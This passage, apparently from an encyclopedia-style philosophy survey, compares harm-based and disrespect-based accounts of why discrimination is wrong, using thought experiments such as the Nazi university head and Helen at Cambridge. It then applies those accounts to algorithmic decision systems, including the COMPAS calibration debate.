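Thomsen separates the two claims with the example of a student, Adam, who is deciding whether to invite his classmates Fatima and Christopher to form a study group that would benefit all three. In one version, Adam gives less weight to Fatima's benefit because she is Arabic, and leaves her out. In another, he discounts her benefit just as much but also enjoys the company of Arabic people, so the two attitudes cancel out and he invites both classmates. Adam is equally disrespectful in both versions, but Thomsen thinks that in the second there is something wrong with Adam and nothing wrong with his invitation.

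A defender of the strong thesis can say that the disrespect counts against the invitation but the good of including Fatima easily outweighs it. Intuition may not be sensitive enough to rule this out. Still, it would be odd to think that Adam has even a slight reason not to invite her.

### Nazi University

Much of the criticism of Lippert-Rasmussen's account starts from a case he supplies himself. The head of a German university in the 1930s discriminates against a Jewish lecturer over promotion. The lecturer emigrates to the United States and ends up much better off than if he had stayed. The head therefore seems to have done him no harm, and so no wrong.

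In *Harmless Discrimination* (2015), Adam Slavny and Tom Parr go through the available replies. One reply is that the act was wrong because the head had good reason to expect harm, and the good outcome was a coincidence. This fits badly with the 2006 article, where Lippert-Rasmussen says that a beneficial act is not wrong, though an agent who had reason to expect harm may still be blameworthy. He needs to decide whether expected harm makes the act wrong or only the agent blameworthy.

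One can also reply that the head contributed to a persecution that did enormous harm to other people, or that the lecturer suffered a local harm, a setback in one part of his life, because he wanted the promotion and did not get it.

The remaining reply changes the baseline, the alternative situation we compare the lecturer's actual life to. Lippert-Rasmussen considers three baselines. To illustrate them with invented numbers, suppose the lecturer's life in America contains 60 units of well-being.

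| Baseline | Lecturer's well-being at the baseline | Effect of the act |
|---|---|---|
| The head does not discriminate, and everything else happens as it then would have | 10 | 50 better off |
| The head does not discriminate, and neither does anyone else from then on | 75 | 15 worse off |
| The head does not discriminate, and everyone else acts permissibly from then on | 85 | 25 worse off |

The lower two baselines give the verdict most people want, but they also seem to condemn too much. Suppose a different head, an opponent of the Nazis, sees what is coming and denies Jewish lecturers promotion so that they will leave while they can. This head also leaves the lecturer 15 units worse off than he would be in a Germany free of discrimination, even though the head may have saved his life.

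Discrimination does no harm on any of the three baselines when something innocent would have caused the same loss. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses for another purpose, a manager fires a woman because she is a woman, but a more senior manager would have fired her anyway for passing trade secrets to a competitor. That dismissal would have been neither discriminatory nor impermissible, so she is no worse off than she would be on any of the baselines.

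In *Harm and Discrimination* (2019), Katharina Berndt Rasmussen argues that problems of this kind show that the usual concept of harm is too narrow. That concept compares how well a person's life goes with how well it would otherwise have gone. She proposes that being the object of a bad motive or negative attitude can itself be a harm, even if it does not lower the person's well-being. On this view, the fired woman is harmed whatever the senior manager would have done. But the proposal brings the harm-based account very close to its rivals. Slavny and Parr object to a similar move, which counts every affront to dignity as a harm, because it answers opposing views "simply by colonising them".

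### Cambridge University and Racist Voter

Slavny and Parr construct an example meant to defeat all the replies at once. Helen, an admissions officer at Cambridge, dislikes being around dark-skinned students. She has read *Born Free and Equal?* and believes it would be wrong to harm them, so she rejects them only after securing each of them an extra place at Oxford. The applicants don't mind which university they attend, and nobody else loses a place.

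It is not a coincidence that the applicants are unharmed, because Helen would not reject them if rejection would harm them. She also hides her discrimination so well that people think she promotes racial equality, so she does not contribute to a racist culture. Changing the baseline for measuring harm makes no difference either, since nobody else would have treated the applicants wrongly.

Helen does still deny the applicants a place at Cambridge, which might count as a local harm for which Oxford compensates them. Slavny and Parr therefore add cases without even that:

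- Helen rejects nobody, but gives the dark-skinned applicants the additional option of going to Oxford. In a further version they prefer Oxford, so they benefit.
- A teacher who hands out unjustified detentions spares pupils from ethnic minorities, because he would rather not spend time with them.
- A member of a firm votes against hiring an applicant because of her skin colour, knowing that his colleagues have already agreed to appoint her.

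Slavny and Parr think that all these people act wrongly. If so, harm is not a necessary condition of wrongful discrimination.

Lippert-Rasmussen could question whether these additional cases meet his definition of discrimination, since the voter, for example, knows that his vote disadvantages nobody. But he does not think an act is permissible just because it falls outside the definition, so he would still have to say whether the voter acts wrongly.

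Arneson, who also holds a harm-based view, denies that acting on a bad attitude is enough to make an act wrong. He imagines angrily sticking pins in a Justin Bieber doll, knowing that this cannot hurt the singer. In *Revisiting Harmless Discrimination*, Parr agrees that this is not wrong, but replies that bad intentions can make a discriminatory act wrong only if there is some probability that the act will affect its target, though the effect need not be harmful. Helen's acts meet this condition because they determine where the applicants can study.

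The condition makes the voter a much less useful example. He knows that his vote will not change the result, so casting it seems a lot like sticking a pin in the doll. Parr allows that an act can affect someone even when she would have received the same treatment anyway, but the vote against the applicant seems to play no part in what happens to her.

Slavny and Parr have a separate objection, which applies even when discrimination is harmful. Suppose Helen rejects the applicants without arranging places for them at Oxford, so they lose the chance of a good education. The harm-based account correctly implies that she acts wrongly, but Slavny and Parr say that its explanation is incomplete. They argue that the harm makes her act worse, but whatever made it wrong in the harmless case still makes it wrong here. They add that many people would judge her act wrong without first asking whether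 it harmed anyone.

The first point assumes that Helen acted wrongly in the harmless case, so it will not persuade anyone who thinks she acted permissibly. The appeal to what people would judge is also inconclusive. We can tell that a drunk driver acts wrongly before we know whether he hit anyone, and the risk of harm explains why his act is wrong.

### A killing that nobody discovers

Andreas Bengtson raises the problem with an example in *Is Discrimination Harmful?* Gunner wants to kill someone and sees a Black person and a white person. He shoots the Black person because he believes Black people are morally inferior. The victim dies at once without suffering, nobody else suffers, and nobody ever finds out. Bengtson argues that it is hard to explain on the harm-based account who is worse off, because the victim no longer exists.

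The most common answer to this puzzle about death is deprivationism, the view that death is bad for someone if they would have been better off on balance had they not died then. This answers the ordinary version of the case, where a victim with forty good years ahead loses those years. Bengtson replies that the shooting would still be wrong if the victim's life would not have been worth living, or if a truck would have killed him a moment later. He is right, but such cases are a problem for anyone who explains why killing is wrong by what the victim loses. Bengtson suggests that the difficulty may extend to harmless killings in general.

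Bengtson also says that the account must explain why the killing is wrong as discrimination, which is harder to do. If Gunner had tossed a coin to decide which of the two people to shoot, and had shot the Black person as a result, the victim would have lost the same forty years. Most people think something further is wrong with the racist killing. Deprivationism explains why it is bad to be shot, but it does not distinguish between the two shootings. A mental-state theorist can point to Gunner's belief, and Hellman can say that even a secret act demeans someone when it would express denigration if people knew about it.

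### What the separation of act and agent can explain

Lippert-Rasmussen would presumably say that the difference lies in Gunner, since Lippert-Rasmussen thinks a discriminator can be at fault even when the act is not wrong. When the discriminator is not at fault either, for example because they are trying to strengthen the other person's resolve, he doubts that we have any firm intuition that something is wrong.

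Slavny and Parr think this commits him to implausible verdicts in other cases. Suppose a criminal threatens to kill a woman's family unless she robs a post office, and she robs it purely for the thrill. Or suppose A has given C a dose of poison that will kill him slowly and painfully, and B, who also wants C dead, gives him a second dose that makes his death quick. If intentions never affect permissibility, the woman and B both act permissibly. The robbery seems to me the weaker example, because nobody would advise her to let her family die rather than rob the post office. The verdict on B is harder to accept, because he sets out to kill a man and succeeds.

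Thomsen questions whether disrespect explains our reaction to Helen. She may just have a brute aversion. Even if she does discount the applicants' interests, we may be reacting to the risk of segregation and offence, to her breach of professional duty, or to her character. He imagines a Helen without prejudice who arranges the Oxford places to win a drunken bet that she can subvert admissions along racial lines. He finds her actions about as objectionable as the racist Helen's.

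If he is right, disrespect explains little of what is wrong in the original case. But the harm-based account still faces the same objection. If both Helens act wrongly because they betray their office, and nobody is worse off, something other than harm makes their acts wrong. The harm theorist has to say either that the risk of segregation and offence makes them wrong, or that neither Helen acts wrongly.

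In *Does harm or disrespect make discrimination wrong?*, Hallsson and colleagues (2023) report an experiment in which ordinary people responded to short scenarios and held that both harm and disrespect make discrimination wrong. This gives some support to pluralism, though Thomsen would ask whether participants were judging the acts or the people who performed them.

The sabbatical and the study group remain difficult for the disrespect accounts. The professor ought to refuse the sabbatical and Adam ought to invite Fatima, whatever either of them thinks, so it is hard to see what they should have changed except their thoughts. The harm-based account has more trouble with Gunner's victim and with the woman whom a senior manager would have fired anyway. The manager is sexist and Gunner is racist, but those are facts about their character, and the woman's complaint is about what the manager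 did to her.

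## Automated decisions made without discriminatory intent

Gunner and the sexist manager have attitudes that someone can object to. Employers, banks, hospitals and courts now leave many decisions partly or wholly to automated systems, which have no attitudes. A typical system uses data about a person to calculate the probability that the person has some property, such as being someone who will repay a loan, and recommends a decision based on whether that probability is above a threshold.

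An automated decision system can disadvantage a group that nobody meant to disadvantage. Thomsen, in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, describes two ways this can happen. First, the system may use accurate correlations. If it predicts basketball ability from height, it will favour men without using sex as a variable. Second, the data may be bad. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily out of prejudice, they will record more of its crime, and a system trained on their records will overestimate the danger its residents pose. Since a system may use thousands of variables, its developers may not notice either problem.

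### Direct, indirect or neither?

It is not always clear whether such a system discriminates directly or indirectly, because it may use proxies, which are data that stand in for group membership. Suppose a bank deletes sex from its records, but its system combines job titles, shopping habits and places of study in a way that separates women from men almost perfectly, and then offers the women worse terms. The discrimination does not seem direct, because nothing in the system represents anyone as a woman. But it does not seem indirect either, because the rule sorts applicants much as a sexist banker would, and so is hardly neutral.

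In *Neither Direct, Nor Indirect* (2025), Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre and Lippert-Rasmussen argue that some clear cases of discrimination are neither direct nor indirect, including prominent cases of algorithmic discrimination. They call these cases non-direct discrimination and propose adding them as a third category to the usual two. They think the new category also makes sense of some discrimination that results from implicit bias.

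If the harm-based account is right, the new category should make little difference to how wrong such discrimination is, because the same loss to the same people counts equally under any of the three labels. The category matters more to anyone who thinks the wrong depends on how the discriminator represents or regards people.

### Disrespect without a disrespectful decision-maker

In *Fairness in Machine Learning*, Binns (2017) sets out the problem for mental-state accounts. If a decision is wrongful discrimination only when the decision-maker has an objectionable attitude, a system that cannot feel contempt or animosity cannot wrongfully discriminate. Its decisions might still be wrong for some other reason.

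Defenders of mental-state accounts can look for the relevant attitude in the people involved with the system. Some developers might deliberately build in a bias or negligently overlook a disparity. Binns also suggests that when a model learns from discriminatory human judgments, we can criticise its output as we would the collective judgment of a committee. He regards these as special cases and concludes that mental-state accounts do not transfer naturally to algorithms.

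Eidelson's version may apply to automated decisions better than Binns allows. Eidelson thinks respect requires making an effort to learn people's interests. A company that deploys a system without checking how it affects women may not be making that effort, even if nobody there thinks less of women. But suppose the company runs every reasonable check and the system still shuts women out because of a correlation nobody could have foreseen. It is hard to find disrespect in anyone's deliberation, though the women are just as badly affected.

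Hellman's account doesn't face this problem, because on her view an act can demean people whatever the agent intends. In *When is algorithmic discrimination wrong?*, Reinhardt applies her account to algorithms and sees two advantages. The account covers "emergent discrimination", where the way a system links data produces demeaning patterns that no developer intended. It also doesn't require the victims to feel demeaned, which matters because people often don't know how a system has classified them. Reinhardt drops Hellman's requirement that the agent be in a superior position, and uses Kant's idea of the respect we owe others to explain why demeaning people is wrong.

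Applying Hellman's theory to automated decisions works well when a system's output has an obvious social meaning. It is less clear what a bank expresses by charging more to people who shop late at night and recently changed their phone contract. The theory relies heavily on the history of the trait, and these traits have no such history. A defender could say that the bank demeans women if the combination picks them out, but customers who see only the price have nothing to interpret.

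### Who is worse off, and compared with what?

On the harm-based account, discrimination can be wrong even if no objectionable attitude lies behind it and it sends no demeaning message. The principle that Lippert-Rasmussen takes from Arneson covers institutions and practices as well as individual actions, so it can apply to an automated system without modification. Its implications for such systems have to be inferred, because in his own work on algorithms he argues from fairness and from duties to victims of injustice.

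Suppose a benefits office can leave decisions to its officers or adopt an automated system, and all that matters is how many eligible people it wrongly refuses. Each wrongful refusal lowers the person's well-being by 10 units. Everyone is equally deserving, but members of a minority are worse off, so their losses get a priority weight of 1.5.

| | Minority members refused | Majority members refused | Loss of moral value |
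|---|---|---|---|
| Officers | 100 | 100 | 1,500 + 1,000 = 2,500 |
| Automated system | 120 | 40 | 1,800 + 400 = 2,200 |
| Retrained system | 90 | 60 | 1,350 + 600 = 1,950 |

If the office can choose only between its officers and the first system, it ought to adopt the system, even though this creates a gap between the groups and wrongly refuses 20 more members of the minority. If the priority weight is above 3, it ought to keep the officers. Once a retrained system is available, using the first system is wrong, though it still does less damage than the officers do. An office that could not have known about the retrained system would be blameless for using the first one, but its choice would still be wrong.

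On Lippert-Rasmussen's account, a system that harms a disadvantaged group may be permissible, or even required. He accepts this for discrimination in general, and his principle makes no exception for algorithms. The harm also depends on how many users a system has. If every employer in a city buys the same hiring software, they will all reject the same people, and the harm will accumulate as he describes for prejudiced employers.

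He comes closest to making this kind of calculation himself in an article in Danish, *Er indirekte diskrimination uretfærdig?* ("Is indirect discrimination unjust?", 2023). Suppose a university department has equal numbers of men and women and sex-neutral rules for pay rises. Sixty men get a rise of 10,000 each, and forty women get 100,000 each. Fewer women than men benefit, but women receive 4 million of the 4.6 million. The rules disadvantage women if we count the people who benefit, but they disadvantage men if we compare averages.

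Neither answer takes account of how well off these people already were. The women's rises might all go to the best-paid staff and the men's to the worst-paid. Lippert-Rasmussen therefore considers a priority principle, on which a practice disadvantages a group if its members gain less per head than others once we weight the gains morally. He thinks this principle is arguably more plausible, but adopting it would change which practices count as indirect discrimination. He concludes that indirect discrimination, as people usually understand it, is not unjust in itself. He does not conclude that the law should permit it, since there can be good reasons to ban practices that are not unjust in themselves.

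### Thomsen on harm without intent

Thomsen defends a harm-based account designed for these cases. He first rejects the idea that a system is morally bad just because some statistic differs between groups. Suppose a hospital's system diagnoses tumours perfectly, and tumours are malignant in 50% of majority patients and 20% of minority patients. The hospital could equalise the rates of malignant diagnoses only by misdiagnosing people. Or suppose the system is 99% accurate for the majority and 95% accurate for the minority, and nobody can improve the lower figure. Making it less accurate for the majority would equalise accuracy but help no one. Thomsen thinks there is no reason at all to make either change.

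It matters instead which classifications are bad for people, and this depends on the decision. Any wrong diagnosis makes a patient worse off, whereas a prisoner seeking parole is worse off with any prediction that he will reoffend, even if it is correct, and benefits from a wrong prediction that he won't. Thomsen thinks this explains why equal accuracy seems important in some settings and equal distribution of the types of error in others.

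A bad classification may have been unavoidable, however, so it does not show that the system caused harm. If nobody could make the system more accurate for minority patients, on Thomsen's view it doesn't harm them by being less accurate for them. But whether anyone could improve it depends on what we hold fixed. Developers may be unable to improve the system with the data they have, but the data may be poor because hospitals never collected enough from minority patients. If we compare the system with one the hospitals could have built by collecting more data, it does harm those patients.

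Thomsen's hardest case is a university with 100 places. Retraining its admissions system changes who gets in, but not how many applicants are rejected. This raises the question of how a system that rejects mostly minority applicants causes harm rather than only redistributing it. Thomsen answers that the same rejection often does more damage to people who are already vulnerable, and that visible differences between groups can cause stigma and loss of trust.

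Lippert-Rasmussen's account gives a further answer, which Thomsen mentions only as a possibility. Even if rejection harms every applicant equally, the harm counts for more when the applicant is worse off. Thomsen's version does not rely on this weighting, so people who reject prioritarianism can accept it. But it explains less about cases where members of a minority are worse off without being more vulnerable to the particular loss.

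Thomsen adds that developers who want to minimise harm will often have to treat groups differently on purpose, for instance by accounting for differences in vulnerability. On both versions of the harm-based account, direct differential treatment may be the remedy for indirect discrimination.

### COMPAS and the meaning of a risk score

Lippert-Rasmussen's most detailed work on algorithms concerns COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to estimate an offender's risk of reoffending. It gave each offender a score from 1 to 10, using information such as employment, housing and criminal record, but not race. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that its error rates differed by race. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly classed 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as dangerous. Among those who did, it had wrongly classed 28.0% of black defendants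 and 47.7% of white defendants as not dangerous.

Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, accepted the figures but denied that they showed unfairness. It said the tool was calibrated across groups, meaning that black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend.

When base rates differ between groups, as recorded reoffending rates did here, an imperfect tool cannot in general have both calibration and equal error rates. (The recorded rates may be misleading, since police and courts know whom they have charged or convicted, not who has reoffended.) If the false positive rates are equalised, the same score will therefore correspond to different rates of recorded reoffending in different groups. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen asks whether that would be unfair.

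### Job Market

His test case is an ordinary hiring decision in which 500 men and 500 women apply for a position. Because past sexist discrimination kept women from getting the necessary experience, 180 of the men but only 20 of the women are qualified. The hiring committee ignores sex and correctly judges 90% of the qualified applicants and 90% of the unqualified ones.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
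| Qualified applicants whom the committee passes | 162 of 180 | 18 of 20 |
| Unqualified applicants whom the committee passes | 32 of 320 | 48 of 480 |
| Qualified share of those who pass | 162 of 194 (84%) | 18 of 66 (27%) |

The false positive rate is 10% for both sexes, and so is the false negative rate. But calibration fails badly, since a man who passes is about three times as likely to be qualified as a woman who passes. To see why, let *p* be the base rate, *f* the false positive rate and *n* the false negative rate. The qualified share of those who pass is then

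*p*(1 − *n*) / [*p*(1 − *n*) + (1 − *p*)*f*].

The share is higher for men only because *p* is 0.36 for men and 0.04 for women; *f* and *n* are the same for both sexes. To raise the women's share to the men's while still passing 18 qualified women, the committee would have to cut the number of unqualified women it passes from 48 to three or four.

Researchers often test for bias by sending employers matched applications that differ only in whether the name suggests a man or a woman. Such a test would find no bias in this committee, and Lippert-Rasmussen thinks most people would agree that there is none. But then three plausible claims cannot all be true:

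1. Lack of calibration does not amount to unfair bias in hiring.
2. Hiring and sentencing do not differ in this respect.
3. Lack of calibration does amount to unfair bias in sentencing.

To support the claim about hiring, he supposes that the committee gives every man five extra points. This reduces the miscalibration but may not remove it. If fairness required calibration, men could then still complain of bias against them, despite getting a bonus for being men.

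Lippert-Rasmussen defends the claim that hiring and sentencing are alike by rejecting the differences people might point to. One is that sentencing involves a computer. He imagines a committee filling one post and a computer filling another, with the same applicants for both posts and the same verdict on each applicant. He finds it incredible that anyone could complain of unfair bias in one case but not the other. Another proposed difference is that sentencing imposes a harm while hiring confers a benefit. He replies that what made the selection fair would not change if the job turned out to be a bad one. He admits that he has not proved the two cases alike, but thinks the burden of proof is on those who distinguish them.

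Lippert-Rasmussen rejects the remaining claim, about sentencing, by adapting an argument of Robert Long's. Long argues that a black defendant has no procedural complaint about the unequal false positive rates, because COMPAS would have given the same score to a white defendant with the same record. Lippert-Rasmussen replies that this argument, if it works, also rules out complaints about miscalibration. In Job Market, an unqualified man and an unqualified woman each had a 10% chance of passing, so the man was not disadvantaged by being a man.

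One might object that if the black defendant had been white, his schooling, job and neighbourhood would probably have been different too. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks this bears on social justice more broadly but not on whether the procedure was fair.

Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that calibration is not necessary for fairness, at least where the lack of it reflects different base rates. He is confident that we should judge algorithms and hiring committees by the same standard, but less sure which of the three claims to give up. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, disagrees about calibration and makes equal predictive values across groups the only criterion of procedural fairness. A computer that reproduced the committee's verdicts would not meet this criterion.

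Lippert-Rasmussen's argument supports ProPublica's side less than it may seem to. He suggests that courts might promote fairness by adjusting scores to equalise error rates. But if he accepts Long's argument that unequal false positive rates are not enough to make a procedure unfair, it is unclear what unfairness the adjustment would correct. In *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), he more cautiously allows that perhaps neither measure defines fairness.

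None of these arguments presupposes the harm-based account, and a disrespect theorist could accept them all. They concern whether a procedure is fair, whereas desert-prioritarianism requires comparing what happens to people under the available procedures. Lippert-Rasmussen says that preventing crime and maintaining political legitimacy also matter, and he does not argue that judges should adjust the scores. On the harm-based account, the case for adjusting them would depend on whether the gains to defendants outweighed any losses to future victims of crime, many of whom may be badly off too.

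### Treating people as individuals

Some people object to any statistical system, however accurate, because it does not treat people as individuals. Binns notes that, on this view, automated decisions would be wrong by design, since a deterministic model gives the same output for any two people with the same recorded attributes.

Lippert-Rasmussen allows that people may have a claim to the treatment that their own characteristics call for. But, as in his prison guard example, judging people by their group may satisfy this claim better than judging each person badly. By the same reasoning, an applicant gains nothing from an interviewer's personal attention if the interviewer judges her less accurately than a model would. Binns reports Frederick Schauer's related argument that an employer who stops rejecting smokers as unproductive and uses a test instead is still generalising, this time from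 test scores to performance at work.

Lippert-Rasmussen distinguishes between judging someone solely by the properties of a group and counting group membership as one piece of evidence among others, while staying open to signs that the person is different. A model with many variables can take account of such signs only if they are in its data. A defendant whose life changed last month may reasonably complain that the model leaves this out.

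### Compounding injustice

Even an accurate and well-calibrated system may use facts that exist only because of earlier wrongs. A defendant may be unemployed because employers discriminated against him, and his unemployment then raises his risk score. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) argues that people have a reason not to compound past injustice. Roughly, people compound an injustice when facts that result from it form part of their reason for disadvantaging its victims further.

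In *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that a duty not to cause additional harm to people who are already unjustly worse off explains the intuitions better than Hellman's duty not to compound injustice. He adds that we may also have a duty not to implicate ourselves in injustice. In *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World* (2022), he appeals to a "proportionality duty" not to disproportionately disadvantage a group that is already unjustly disadvantaged. He argues that the idea of compounding illegitimately gets some of its appeal from this duty, and that algorithms rarely violate some versions of Hellman's duty anyway.

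Suppose one bank refuses loans to some women because they have few savings, and they have few savings because employers underpaid them. Another bank closes its only branch in a district where underpaid women live because the lease has run out, and the women lose access to loans. Only the first bank compounds an injustice, since the second bank's reason has nothing to do with the women's poverty. If both decisions seem equally objectionable, the objection cannot be that a bank relied on a fact that resulted from injustice.

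The proportionality duty fits well with giving priority to the badly off, but desert-prioritarianism does not entail it. The duty protects people whose disadvantage is unjust, while the priority weight depends only on how badly off someone is, so someone poor through bad luck gets the same weight as an equally poor victim of discrimination. Lippert-Rasmussen also claims only that the duty fully explains why compounding injustice is wrong when people do it without disrespect. Disrespect could therefore still make some uses of an algorithm wrong, which the strict version of his harm-based account rules out.

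### Social equality and negligence

In *When Do Unequal Results Amount to Wrongful Indirect Discrimination?*, Cossette-Lefebvre offers an alternative that does not depend on adding up well-being. He starts from relational egalitarianism, the view that equality consists in people treating and regarding one another as equals. Relational egalitarians have trouble explaining what is wrong with a rule that treats everyone alike but has unequal results. Cossette-Lefebvre rejects existing explanations that appeal to compounding injustice or to negligence. He proposes instead that a practice with unequal results is wrongful if it either contributes in a certain way to a group's structural disadvantage or amounts to wrongful negligence.

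Cossette-Lefebvre's view differs from the harm-based account most clearly when a careless choice makes no difference to anyone's well-being. Suppose a company installs hiring software without testing it, and the software rejects far more women than men. Its old recruiters would have rejected the same people, and no better method was available. On the harm-based account, the company may deserve blame for not testing the software, but installing it did not wrong the women. Cossette-Lefebvre can say that the company acted wrongly if it was negligent in not testing the software.
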